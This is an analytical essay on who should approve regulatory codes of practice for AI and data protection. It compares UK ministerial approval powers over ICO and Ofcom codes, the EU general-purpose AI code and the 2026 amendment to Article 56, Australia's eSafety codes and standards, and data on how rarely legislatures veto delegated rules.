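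England and Fox also objected that the regulations could give ministers further powers, with no guarantee that Parliament would have to approve each use of them. For example, the Act expressly allows regulations to let the minister set the thresholds that determine which AI services face particular duties. The memorandum's assurances about predictable use do not settle this point, because a later government will be bound by the wording of the Act and may want something quite different from the ministers who wrote the memorandum.

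Companies may also gain a new way to resist the rules. Courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can strike down regulations that exceed the power Parliament gave or breach human rights. A chatbot company could therefore challenge duties in regulations that it would have had to accept in an Act, and even the threat of a case might delay those duties. Yan reports that critics also worry that companies would find it easier to lobby a few ministers than a large number of MPs.

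Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, told Yan that the change amounted to adding about a third of the Online Safety Act again. She also thought the choice of bill distorted the policy. A power in the Crime and Policing Bill had to concern illegal activity, but many worries about chatbots are about addiction and mental health. Ministers could end up with sweeping authority over illegal activity involving chatbots but no authority, under this power, over the other harms.

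Two of the academics Yan consulted were less alarmed. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist at Middlesex University, said that online threats emerge very quickly and that the powers "aren't necessarily a blank cheque", because they relate to specific harms. Elena Abrusci, a lawyer at Brunel University, said the approach was not a dramatic change, because the Online Safety Act already let ministers extend the offences it covered through regulations. She still worried that such broad powers would hinder accountability. Martellozzo is right that the purpose of the powers limits them, but it restricts the harms ministers may address much more than the methods they may use.

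The government added the clause at report stage in the Lords, after the Commons had finished its detailed work on the Bill. MPs could influence it only during the short stage when they consider Lords amendments. They will not be able to amend the regulations either. England and Fox would keep that rule but let MPs amend the motion to approve important regulations, making their approval conditional on specified changes. That would suit codes too, since MPs could tell the regulator or minister exactly what to fix and leave the drafting to them.

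Peers doubted that the regulations would come with enough information to judge them. On 18 March, a crossbench peer complained that ministers very often brought regulations forward without any impact assessment (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The peer added that none of the past year's regulations on online safety had been "particularly impressive".

Critics made the same complaint about late powers again in the autumn. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the government tabled an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October, with regulations and consultation to follow. The government wanted to understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and stop them from recurring. In an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argued that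 the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. She complained that it had arrived at the last substantive stage for amendments.

### Waiting for the regulations

In February 2026 the UK government promised to "move fast" to bring all chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. On 14 April a minister told the Commons that a new power would remove any doubt about whether those duties covered services like Grok, and offered to report to Parliament on progress by the end of the year, according to Parallel Parliament. Baroness Kidron had proposed writing offences for supplying harmful chatbots directly into the Bill. When the Lords debated the government's alternative on 16 April, one peer objected that the progress report would "protect absolutely no one today", according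 to Parallel Parliament.

Section 249 of the Crime and Policing Act requires the report by 31 December 2026, unless ministers lay draft regulations first. It sets no deadline for the regulations. Parliament was stricter about the separate power to restrict children's access to online services. Section 71 of the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* required ministers to publish a timeline within three months, unless they had already made the first regulations. The timeline had to provide for those regulations to reach Parliament within a further year.

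No draft regulations on illegal AI content seem to have appeared by late November. In July DSIT promised to close the gap "swiftly" but gave no date in its chapter on chatbots. On 24 November, in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, Ofcom still described the duties on illegal content as something the government planned to introduce. Nine months had passed since the promise to move fast. Some delay was likely, because ministers had always intended to consult first. But England and Fox had argued in March that a short, single-subject bill could pass in weeks, or even days, once a government knew what it wanted. Deciding on the duties has been the slow part, and taking the power early did not speed it up.

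## The case for leaving the decision to the regulator after consultation

Legislators and ministers usually have their say on a code after specialists have finished writing it. Under a different design, they comment earlier, alongside firms, charities and members of the public, and the regulator decides after considering the comments.

Supporters of this design tend to start with expertise, but their case is stronger when it also considers timing, since a minister who makes the final decision can get expert advice too. Suppose a regulator proposes that a person must check every job application that software rejects. Employers object, unions reply, and after two consultations the regulator settles on requiring a check only when an applicant complains. A minister who then changes the rule probably knows less about the compromise than the people who argued over it, and they get no chance to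 comment on the new version.

Codes also take so long to write that the government may change in the meantime. In July 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) sent ministers a code on using personal data for journalism, eighteen months after its first consultation. Britain had three prime ministers in that time, and responsibility for data protection moved to a new department. If the code had needed ministerial approval, the ICO would have drafted it for one minister and submitted it to another. A new government is entitled to change policy, but it can do so openly by asking Parliament to amend the duties that the code explains.

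Firms lobby both regulators and ministers, but ministers are often also trying to attract investment, so a company can offer to build a data centre or threaten to cancel one. A regulator has less reason to give way. This advantage shrinks if the regulator oversees only a few companies and depends on them for information, as a regulator of frontier AI probably would. The ICO is less exposed to this problem because it regulates the whole economy.

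The ICO also oversees how the government uses personal data, so a minister who approved its codes would be approving rules that apply to their own department.

### Three versions of the minister's role

The Conservative government proposed in 2021 that ministers should approve the ICO's codes. It introduced a data protection bill in July 2022, withdrew it and introduced another on 8 March 2023, according to the House of Commons Library. The November 2023 print of the *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* contained the approval power in clause 33. When the bill reached the Lords, clause 35 let the minister make recommendations instead.

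The Commons made the change at report stage on 29 November. More than 150 pages of amendments, mostly the government's, had appeared only a few days earlier, according to Connected by Data's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2023). A motion to send the bill back to committee won 209 votes but failed. The bill got no further than committee stage in the Lords. Its last recorded activity was on 20 March 2024, before that year's general election, according to Westminster Brief's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*. Labour's replacement, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, contains neither power.

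| | Approval (clause 33) | Recommendation (clause 35) | 2025 Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the minister can do with the final text | Approve or refuse it | Recommend changes | Only lay it before Parliament |
| Time for the minister to decide | 40 working days | 40 working days | No decision to make |
| Deadline for laying the code | None | None | None |
| Who must give reasons | The minister, for a refusal | The Commissioner, for accepting or rejecting each recommendation | Neither, at this stage |
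| Who must reply | The Commissioner, by revising and resubmitting the code | The Commissioner, within 40 working days or a longer agreed period | Nobody |
| Who has the last word before Parliament | The minister | The Commissioner | The Commissioner |

Under clause 33, the minister could refuse a code on any ground. The Commissioner then had to revise it "in the light of" the minister's published reasons and submit it again, with no limit on the number of rounds. A Commissioner who thought the minister was wrong could not get the original text to Parliament.

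Clause 35 moved the duty to give reasons from the minister to the Commissioner. The minister had to publish any recommendations but did not have to justify them. The Commissioner could reject them all, and the minister would still have to lay the code. To accept a change to the wording, the Commissioner would apparently have had to withdraw the code and resubmit it, giving the minister another 40 working days to comment. This gave a Commissioner who was short of time a reason to reject changes.

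The two clauses also differed on what happened if the minister did nothing. Under clause 35, a minister who made no recommendations had to lay the code. Clause 33 required a decision within 40 working days but made no provision for a minister who missed the deadline, so the code would have been held up unless somebody went to court.

The 2025 Act kept the simpler procedure in section 125, *Approval of codes prepared under sections 121 to 124A*. The minister can still try to influence the text earlier, because the Commissioner must consult the minister before preparing a code that the minister has required. But neither of them has to publish what the minister said. Clause 35 was better in this respect, since it would have made the minister's views on the final text public and required the Commissioner to answer them.

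### The Commissioner's objections

In 2021, the government wanted ministers to approve the ICO's codes and its "complex or novel" guidance. Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, objected in the ICO's *Response to DCMS consultation* (2021). She supported the government's plan for expert panels, which the ICO already used, but wanted the ICO to have complete independence over the final text.

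She argued that approval would make the ICO less accountable, because the government could not easily criticise it for the effects of a code a minister had signed off. If somebody challenged the code in court, it might be unclear whether the ICO or the minister should defend it. A veto after consultation could also undermine the contributions people had made and leave businesses less certain about the rules.

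Her point about ownership applies especially to clause 33. A minister who refuses a code and publishes the reasons has clearly made that decision. But the Commissioner would then have had to rewrite the code to deal with the minister's objections and issue it under the ICO's name, so the minister and the Commissioner could each blame the other if the new wording failed.

Her comparison with other regulators was less convincing. She noted that Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority only had to give notice of guidance, and she thought the approval requirements in the draft Online Safety Bill were less extensive than those planned for the ICO. But British workplace safety codes had needed a minister's consent since the 1970s, so requiring approval for a code was not new. A better reason for treating the ICO differently is that it oversees government.

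Her successor, John Edwards, began with similar concerns, but by May 2023 the ICO could "fully support" the second bill. The government had dropped ministerial approval of guidance and agreed that the ICO's chair and board, not the minister, would appoint its chief executive. Edwards called what remained a "limited power" over codes and noted that ministers would have to be open about refusals and Parliament would still have the final say.

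The approval power would have been considerably weaker if it had not covered guidance. If the ICO expected a minister to refuse a code, it could have published much of the same advice in guidance instead. A court would not have had to consider the guidance, as it would a code, but it could have.

### The government's reasons and the European question

The UK government defended the approval power in its June 2022 consultation response. It said that codes were authoritative in practice and that smaller organisations could find them hard to understand and follow. It also said that a minister's approval was important for "democratic accountability" and would be a "final safeguard" before a code reached Parliament. Most respondents had opposed the power, mainly because they feared for the ICO's independence.

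The difficulties of small organisations are a good reason to test drafts on them and estimate their costs, and the government planned to make the ICO carry out impact assessments anyway. Those difficulties are a much weaker reason for ministerial approval, because ministers are not obviously well placed to judge whether a florist can follow a data protection code. The remaining argument for approval was accountability, but the government did not name any code that a minister should have stopped.

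Independence also mattered for trade. Companies can send personal data from the European Union to Britain without extra safeguards because the European Commission has found British data protection "adequate". EU law makes an independent regulator part of that test. Businesses that responded to the consultation worried about losing this status, and Denham warned that the ICO's independence would matter in future adequacy decisions. She also cited Convention 108+, a Council of Europe data protection treaty that requires regulators to "neither seek nor accept instructions". Clause 33 would have required the Commissioner to revise a code if a minister refused to approve it, which comes close to an instruction in a way that a recommendation the Commissioner could reject does not.

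The evidence that fear of the EU's reaction ended the approval power is thin. Edwards had said in May 2023, while the power was still in the bill, that the bill should not endanger adequacy. At report stage in November, an MP asked for a guarantee. The minister, John Whittingdale, replied that the government and everyone it had consulted, including the Commissioner, believed adequacy was safe, according to the debate on his website. These were British predictions about a decision for the European Commission, and ministers had an interest in sounding confident. Concern about the EU explains why the argument over independence mattered so much commercially, but not why the government changed the clause when it did.

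### What the 2025 Act added

Section 124A of the Data Protection Act 2018, which the 2025 Act added, lets ministers make regulations requiring the Commissioner to write a code. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* describes this as authority to ask for a code on any relevant topic. The regulations must describe the data or processing the code will cover and may specify who it is for, but the Commissioner decides what good practice is.

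Ministers could already require codes under the old section 128, which Better Regulation reproduces. Those codes fell outside the parliamentary procedure in section 125, but codes under section 124A must follow it. Courts must also take section 124A codes into account once the Commissioner has issued them. The change therefore gave the codes more legal force and Parliament more control over them.

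Members of Parliament can also press a minister to use the power. In January 2025 Baroness Kidron asked the Lords for better protection of children's data in educational technology. Lord Vallance, for the government, gave a "firm commitment" to require a code on the subject (Hansard, 2025). The ICO was already auditing companies that sell such products. It seems sensible for politicians who hear from worried parents to choose the subject and for a regulator that has inspected the products to write the advice. But each code a minister requires takes staff time, so a minister who asked for several could displace work that the regulator thought more urgent.

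Section 124B created the expert panels. The Commissioner must name a panel's members and publish the reasons for choosing them, and may pay them. If the panel reports on time, the Commissioner makes any changes to the draft that seem appropriate, then publishes it with the report or a summary.

The Commissioner must give reasons for rejecting a panel's recommendation but not for accepting one. If panel members from the software industry persuaded the Commissioner to weaken a requirement, outsiders could see the change by comparing the two drafts but might never learn the reason for it. Clause 35 would have required reasons for both accepting and rejecting a minister's recommendation. The same rule would be useful for panels.

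The Commissioner must also publish an impact assessment covering who is likely to be affected and how, including both organisations and the people whose data they use. For example, an assessment of a code on recruitment software should cover the employer's costs and the applicants whom the software might wrongly reject. The duty does not include a rule for weighing these effects against each other.

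### The code on AI and automated decisions

Ministers used section 124A to require a code on AI and automated decision-making. They made the regulations, SI 2026/425, on 16 April 2026 and laid them before Parliament five days later, according to Digital Watch. The code must include guidance on children's data.

The ICO wanted the code too. Its chief executive, Paul Arnold, set out plans for it in a letter to the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice*. In an update on its economic growth commitments, reported in Wired-Gov's *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments*, the ICO promised a single set of rules for developing or using AI products. It was working with the government on the regulations that would let those rules become a statutory code. Ministers have no power to approve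 or change the code, but the code is part of a growth programme that the ICO reports on to them, so the ICO may still feel pressure over what the code is meant to achieve.

One of the hardest questions is when a person's involvement in an automated decision counts as "meaningful". In its draft guidance on automated decisions, the ICO asks for an active review before the decision takes effect, not a token approval, according to Arnold & Porter. The ICO had investigated recruitment and found that many employers were probably leaving decisions entirely to software without adequately telling applicants. Several did not realise or acknowledge that they were doing so. Such evidence supports leaving the drafting to a regulator, because a minister relying on employers' own accounts might have missed the problem.

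The ICO consulted on that guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026. Linkomies reported in *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27* that the ICO's work plan for the year includes the code. In August, Arnold & Porter expected the final guidance that summer and the statutory code to take effect in 2027. The firm advised businesses to start checking their AI systems against the draft guidance without waiting for the code. The ICO's view could therefore shape how firms behave well before Parliament receives a text it can reject.

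The regulations also bar the expert panel from considering or reporting on any aspect of the code that relates to national security, according to SCL's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The code will not cover the intelligence services' own processing under Part 4 of the Act, but it can cover police forces and private companies whose work sometimes concerns national security. For example, a draft might explain when police may use facial recognition to look for a terrorism suspect. The government has an interest in what that passage says, and the Commissioner must consult the minister about the code, but the independent panel may not consider the passage.

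The restriction has a practical reason, since people chosen for their knowledge of recruitment software may not have security clearance, and the Commissioner has to publish the panel's report or a summary. But a small group of members with clearance could have examined those passages instead and left sensitive details out of the published version.

The loss may be modest for a data protection code, but it would be much greater if a frontier AI law copied the restriction. In the invented code described earlier, developers must test whether a model helps people make biological weapons or can attack a power network. Both tests relate to national security, so a panel under the same restriction could say little about the most important parts of the code.

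The panel is a weaker safeguard than it looks in the Act, because ministers can modify its role or remove it with little attention from Parliament. They can do this for any code they have required under section 124A, through regulations under the negative procedure. In this case, parliamentary committees considered the regulations about a week after they came into force, according to UK Parliament's *Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2026). The Lords' Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *2nd Report* (2026) included an information paragraph on them but did not draw them to the special attention of the House.

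### Who gets heard and who answers for the code

Consultation favours people who can afford to take part. A large software company can pay staff to read a draft, commission research and attend meetings. An applicant whom its software has wrongly rejected may not know that software was involved, so they have no reason to respond.

The ICO's journalism code shows how hard it can be to tell who has gained from a consultation. After considering feedback from the media industry and others in the first consultation, the ICO made the draft much shorter and simpler, according to Ethical Marketing News' *ICO launches second consultation on the draft data protection and journalism code*. It moved background material into supporting notes. A shorter code helps a local newspaper without a lawyer, but it could be less useful to somebody complaining about a newspaper if the detail supporting their complaint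 had moved out of the code.

Giving ministers the final decision would not solve this problem, because well-funded companies can lobby them too, often in private. Panels are a better remedy because they must include people the code is likely to affect, or their representatives, and the power to pay members makes it easier for a small charity to take part. The regulator can also seek out people who would not otherwise respond, as the ICO did when it studied recruitment. But both measures depend on the Commissioner wanting to hear from these people, since the Commissioner chooses the panel and sets its deadline.

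The other main objection is that no elected politician is responsible for the result. If the AI code let employers reject thousands of people after a cursory human check, voters could not remove the Commissioner, and ministers could say that the ICO had made the decision. Supporters of independence can reply that elected politicians still control the law on which the code is based. Parliament wrote the duties, a minister chose the subject, and either House can reject the text before it takes effect. A minister who later dislikes the code can ask Parliament to change the law.

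That reply works better for some parts of a code than others. The ICO can investigate whether employers' staff really review the software's decisions. But how much cost employers should bear to reduce unfair job losses is a political choice as well as a technical one, and a good consultation does not give the Commissioner a mandate to make it. Clause 35 would have let a minister take a public position on that choice and required the Commissioner to respond, without letting the minister delay the code indefinitely. The 2025 Act would have been stronger if it had kept that exchange and also required the minister to give reasons.

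## The case for matching approval to a code's legal force

The outside approval a code needs may depend on what can happen to a firm that ignores it. A legislature that votes on everything a regulator publishes will spend much of its time on text that binds nobody, but without any votes the regulator can in effect make law alone. Supporters of a graduated system would let a regulator publish advice on its own but require ministers or legislators to approve any rule that firms can be fined for breaking.

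Supporters argue mainly that a vote can take as long for a document with little legal force as for one with a lot, but mistakes in the first do less damage. A firm that thinks the advice is wrong can meet its duty in another way, and a regulator that finds the advice too lenient can still enforce the duty.

The European Union relied on this argument in July 2026, when it removed the member states' vote on approving its AI codes.

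### How the EU code won acceptance

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code of practice for general-purpose AI, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, charities and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office organised the work, and the Commission published the result on 10 July 2025. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

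Before developers could rely on the published code, Article 56 of the AI Act required an assessment of whether it adequately covered the duties in Article 53, on documentation and copyright, and Article 55, on systemic risk. On 1 August 2025, the day before those duties began to apply, the Commission issued an opinion that the code was adequate, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reported. The AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed this in its own assessment.

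A company joins the code by signing it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

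### The vote that member states lost

The original Article 56(6), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and "give it a general validity within the Union". The article did not define "general validity". The term probably meant that authorities in every member state would have to recognise the code, but the wording did not oblige companies to sign it.

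The European Parliament cannot veto an implementing act, as it can a delegated act. Member states control it instead, through what EU law calls the examination procedure. The Commission puts its draft to a committee with a representative from each state, and a Commission official chairs the committee without a vote. There are three possible results:

- If a qualified majority supports the draft, the Commission adopts it. That takes at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population.
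- If a qualified majority opposes the draft, the Commission cannot adopt it. It can amend the draft or take it to an appeal committee.
- If neither side has a qualified majority, the Commission can usually decide for itself. It cannot adopt the draft at that stage if a simple majority of states opposes it, or if it concerns certain subjects, including the protection of human health or safety.

If 16 states with 60% of the population had voted to approve a code on catastrophic risks and the other 11 had voted against, neither side would have had a qualified majority. The Commission can adopt most implementing acts after such a vote, but opponents would have had a good argument that this one concerned human safety and so could not be adopted without more support.

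The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amends the AI Act, replaced Article 56(6).

| | Original text | Text of July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who assesses whether a code covers the duties | The AI Office and the AI Board | The Commission, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
| Who publishes the assessment | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission |
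| Who monitors how well the code works | The AI Office and the Board | Mainly the Commission and the Board |
| Whether the Commission can approve a code by implementing act | Yes, after a committee vote | No |

According to Recital 41 of the amending regulation, approval by implementing act is not strictly necessary because the codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

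Losing the committee vote mattered less than it might seem, because member states could never demand one. The Commission chose whether to propose an implementing act, which would have required a vote, and in August 2025 it endorsed the code with an opinion instead.

The change to the first row of the table may matter more, although the recital does not discuss it. Under the original text, the Board and the AI Office assessed each code together, so they could not have published a joint finding that a code was adequate if the Board had found it inadequate. Now the Board gives an opinion and the Commission decides. The Commission must take "utmost account" of that opinion, which is stronger wording than lawmakers use for ordinary consultation, but the new paragraph does not require it to explain any departure from the Board's view.

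### When a code is inadequate

Member states kept their vote on the common rules that the Commission can impose in place of an inadequate code, because the amended Article 56 still requires the examination procedure for those rules. The new Article 50(7) provides the same fallback for codes on marking and labelling AI-generated content.

A company can refuse to sign a code, but it cannot opt out of an implementing act. Member states vote on the implementing act, which fits the argument that approval should match an instrument's legal force.

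However, it also makes it much easier for the Commission to find a code adequate than inadequate. If the Commission accepts a weak code, it has nothing more to do, but if it finds the code inadequate, its staff have to draft common rules and win over a committee of 27 governments, while companies go without an accepted code. A government that thinks the code is too weak can argue on the Board for a finding of inadequacy but cannot force one.

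### How harmonised standards gain their force

The EU applies much more scrutiny to documents that do carry a presumption of conformity, such as harmonised standards. The European Ombudsman explains that, since 1985, EU product laws have tended to set "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to these standards. The Commission asks two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act.

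Experts from national delegations draft the standard. They choose verbs carefully, because "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. An annex matches the clauses to the legal duties they are meant to satisfy, and consultants appointed by the Commission check the matches. National standards bodies then comment and vote. Even then, the standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

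Article 11 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) also allows any member state or the Parliament to object to the Commission that a standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it is supposed to cover. The objector must explain why in detail. The Commission then consults a committee or sector experts and decides whether to publish, restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard. A single government can therefore force a formal decision on a standard, but not on a code.

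The table compares the documents that can fill in the duties on general-purpose models.

| Document | What it does for a developer | What member states can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code of practice | Offers a way to demonstrate compliance, with no presumption | Give an opinion through the AI Board |
| Harmonised standard | Gives a presumption of conformity | Object formally, each on its own |
| Common specification, which the Commission can write if suitable standards are missing | Gives a presumption of conformity | Vote in committee |
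| Common rules, if a code is inadequate | Sets rules for carrying out the duties | Vote in committee |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables* confirms that the presumption of conformity from harmonised standards extends to general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Article 41* confirms this for common specifications. On paper, the EU system is consistent, because member states have more control over every document that has more legal force than a code.

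It also lets a text gain legal force in stages. Developers can follow the code now, and the standards bodies can later turn the measures that work into a harmonised standard. Governments could object then, when they would know more about how the measures had performed. By that stage, however, companies may have built their testing around the code, which would make its basic approach expensive to change.

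More scrutiny is not necessarily more democratic. National standards bodies are often private organisations, and large companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings. A charity may have had a better chance of influencing the code, which took less than a year to write, than of influencing a standard.

### Whether companies can ignore a voluntary code

The case for removing the vote depends on the code really having limited effect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives reasons to doubt this. A developer that does not follow the code must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the law, for instance through a gap analysis against the code's measures. It may also receive more requests for information and model access. For developers that do follow the code, the Commission will concentrate on checking that they keep to it.

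Meta therefore has to understand the code almost as well as Google does. It is in a similar position to a British platform that departs from one of Ofcom's codes and has to record what it did instead. But either House of Parliament can reject Ofcom's codes, while no legislature or committee votes on the EU's.

The AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it began using the code in enforcement later that month, when it sent developers its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes that the requests showed the Office expected companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The wording is Mätzler's rather than the Office's, but taken literally it would make the chapters the measure of compliance even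 for companies that had rejected them.

Officials have also started to read the code as lawyers read a statute. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the part of the safety chapter on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It uses methods that lawyers don't usually need for a document that companies are free to ignore. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of each measure. It also applies *effet utile*, the principle that courts should interpret EU law in a way that makes it effective.

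The American government put this objection more bluntly in August 2025, when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi reported. He also wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The AI Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

The accusation goes too far, since Meta refused to sign and xAI signed one chapter of three, yet both can still offer their models in Europe. Signing does not guarantee protection from enforcement either, because following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as the law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*. If a signatory carries out every measure and its model still falls short of Article 55, the AI Office can act against it. Ofcom could not do the same under Britain's deemed compliance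 rule.

This difference is the best defence of the EU's lighter approval. A weak EU code leaves the AI Office's powers intact, so others have less reason to check the code first. But the public still depends on the Office being willing to look beyond the code, and the Commission has said it will mainly check whether signatories follow the code.

A more serious weakness in the argument is that a code's force can grow after the decision about who should approve it. Much of the pressure on companies that have not signed the code comes from the Commission's enforcement policy, which it can change without a vote. If the Commission began to treat any departure from the code as suspicious, the code would come close to giving a presumption in practice, without any member state having agreed to it. Lawmakers could deal with this by requiring a committee vote before the Commission uses a code as the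 standard for non-signatories.

### One institution with several jobs

The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the codes that the Commission now judges, and it also enforces the underlying duties. The Office provides the AI Board's secretariat too, according to the Commission's description of the Board. An official who found the general-purpose code inadequate would be criticising a project that colleagues had managed for months.

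The Commission's defenders can point out that the independent experts wrote the text, and that an adequacy assessment mainly tells companies what the enforcer will accept, which regulators do all the time. Ofcom, for example, writes its own codes and enforces the duties behind them, but it has to get each new code past a minister and both Houses of Parliament. The Board had a comparable, if weaker, role while it shared the assessment, and the 2026 amendment reduced that role without adding another check.

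Some Board members had wanted more influence even under the old rules. In March 2025, when the code was in its third draft, several asked for more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods, according to the European Commission's published minutes.

The EU's second AI code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, shows why the order of events matters. More than 180 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission issued its opinion that the code was adequate on 8 July and the Board followed on 9 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice*. The new procedure was not yet in force. Officials had probably discussed the text with the Board beforehand, but outsiders could not tell whether the Board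 had changed anything.

Under the new wording, the Commission needs the Board's opinion before it decides. The Commission could make that opinion more useful by publishing it at once and replying in writing to any objection. This would give the Board something close to a recommendation power, and need not delay the decision by more than a few weeks.

### Australia's codes and standards

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 distinguishes codes from standards partly by who writes them. Industry associations draft codes for their part of the industry, such as search engines or app stores. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can register a code if she is satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards" and that the associations have consulted the public. Neither a minister nor Parliament has to approve it. If the industry does not produce a code that she can register, she can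 write a standard herself, but either House of Parliament can disallow it.

A standard also has more immediate force than a code. A company that breaches a standard can face a civil penalty straight away. If a company breaches a registered code, the Commissioner can direct it to comply, and the penalty is for disobeying that direction. A company that misreads a code therefore gets a chance to correct its mistake, which is a reasonable ground for requiring less approval for codes.

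Codes and standards both already cover AI. In 2023 the Commissioner refused to register an industry code for a broad category of websites and apps because she thought its safeguards were too weak. The standard she wrote instead took effect in December 2024. It covers generative AI services that carry a high risk of producing material such as child sexual abuse images, as well as platforms that distribute AI models. AI companion chatbots come under codes she registered in September 2025, which took effect in March 2026. These codes deal with children's access to sexual and other age-restricted material, including through conversations with a chatbot.

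As a result, the Australian Parliament can cancel the rules on high-risk image generators but not those on companion chatbots. The importance of the subject does not easily explain this, since both sets of rules are meant to protect children from serious harm. The difference in legal force is also fairly small. A registered code applies to every company in its part of the industry, including those that did not help write it, and a company that ignores a direction can face the same maximum penalty as one that breaches a standard.

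The industry's involvement in the drafting is a poor substitute for Parliament's approval. It may show that the larger companies can accept a code, but it is weak evidence of whether the code is strict enough to protect children, which the Commissioner has to judge. She has shown that she will send drafts back. In 2023, she delayed a code for search engines until the industry had dealt with the generative AI features that Google and Microsoft were adding. This makes the system work better than it might under a more passive regulator, but Parliament has no remedy under the Act if a later Commissioner registers a weak code.

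### Small changes to a strong code

A regulator may also need to make a trivial change to a document with a great deal of legal force. Parliament would be wasting its time if it had to approve the correction of a mistaken cross-reference in one of Ofcom's codes, for example, so section 48 of the Online Safety Act, in *Codes of practice about duties*, provides a shortcut for minor amendments. Ofcom notifies the minister and, if the minister agrees, issues the amendment, which takes effect 21 days later.

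The section does not define "minor", and the length of an amendment is a bad guide to its effect. Suppose a code recommends that platforms review reports of illegal content within 24 hours. Changing "24" to "72" would alter only two characters but give every platform that follows the code two more days. A better test would be whether the amendment changes what a firm has to do to be treated as complying, and Parliament should see any amendment that does.

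The minister's agreement is a useful check on Ofcom, which might otherwise be tempted to call an awkward change minor. It is less useful when both want to avoid a debate. Section 48 does not require them to tell Parliament about the amendment in advance or to publish their reasons. Ofcom has to publish the amended code within three days of issuing the change, so an MP who spotted a problem would have about two and a half weeks to complain before it took effect, but would not get a vote. Publishing the notice to the minister when Ofcom sends it would give MPs more time and take almost no effort.

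The EU code can change in practice without being amended. The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which aims to make the companies that signed the code apply it consistently. At a meeting on 17 July 2026, the Office explained how it reads several measures, according to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. It said, for example, that companies could use the code's "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what already exists, so a narrow reading of these clauses could require a company to do considerably more before releasing a model.

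The Office published a report of the meeting on 3 August, which at least let outsiders see its interpretation. But a company that dislikes an interpretation can argue against it in the Taskforce and, according to the European Commission, withdraw its signature at any time. A government or charity that thinks an interpretation is too lenient has neither option.

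## How often approval powers are used and what an unused power does

Legislatures hardly ever block rules that others have written. British ministers make most detailed law through statutory instruments. *Licence to kill?* (Fox, 2015) found that either House had rejected 16 of more than 169,000 instruments in the 65 years to the end of 2014. *A dearth of legislative vetoes* (Kaeding and Stack, 2016) counted vetoes in the first ten years in which the European Parliament and the Council could veto the Commission's rules. The table adds figures from the Australian Senate's *Notices of motion for disallowance 1991–2011*.

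| Who could block the rule | Period | Times they did | Approximate share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either House of the UK Parliament | 1950–2014 | 16 | 0.01% |
| Australian Senate | 2001–2011 | 27 | 0.1% |
| European Parliament | 2006–2016 | 13 | Under 0.8% |
| Council of the EU | 2006–2016 | 14 | 0.2% |

The Australian percentage assumes about 24,000 instruments, an estimate based on yearly totals in the Australian Senate's *Delegated legislation, scrutiny and disallowance*. The British percentage is probably too low, because the 169,000 seems to include instruments that Parliament had no chance to reject. Blackwell wrote in *Delegated Legislation*, a Hansard Society briefing from late 2015, that Parliament scrutinises about 1,200 of more than 3,000 instruments a year. Counting only the scrutinised instruments would roughly double the rate, to 0.02%.

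Only five of the European Parliament's vetoes and two of the Council's blocked delegated acts, the kind of rule that can change the AI Act's computing threshold. The other vetoes fell under an older procedure.

Most of these rules came from ministers or the Commission, so they are an imperfect guide to regulators' codes. But the same members vote on both, and in Britain they can only accept or reject the whole text in either case.

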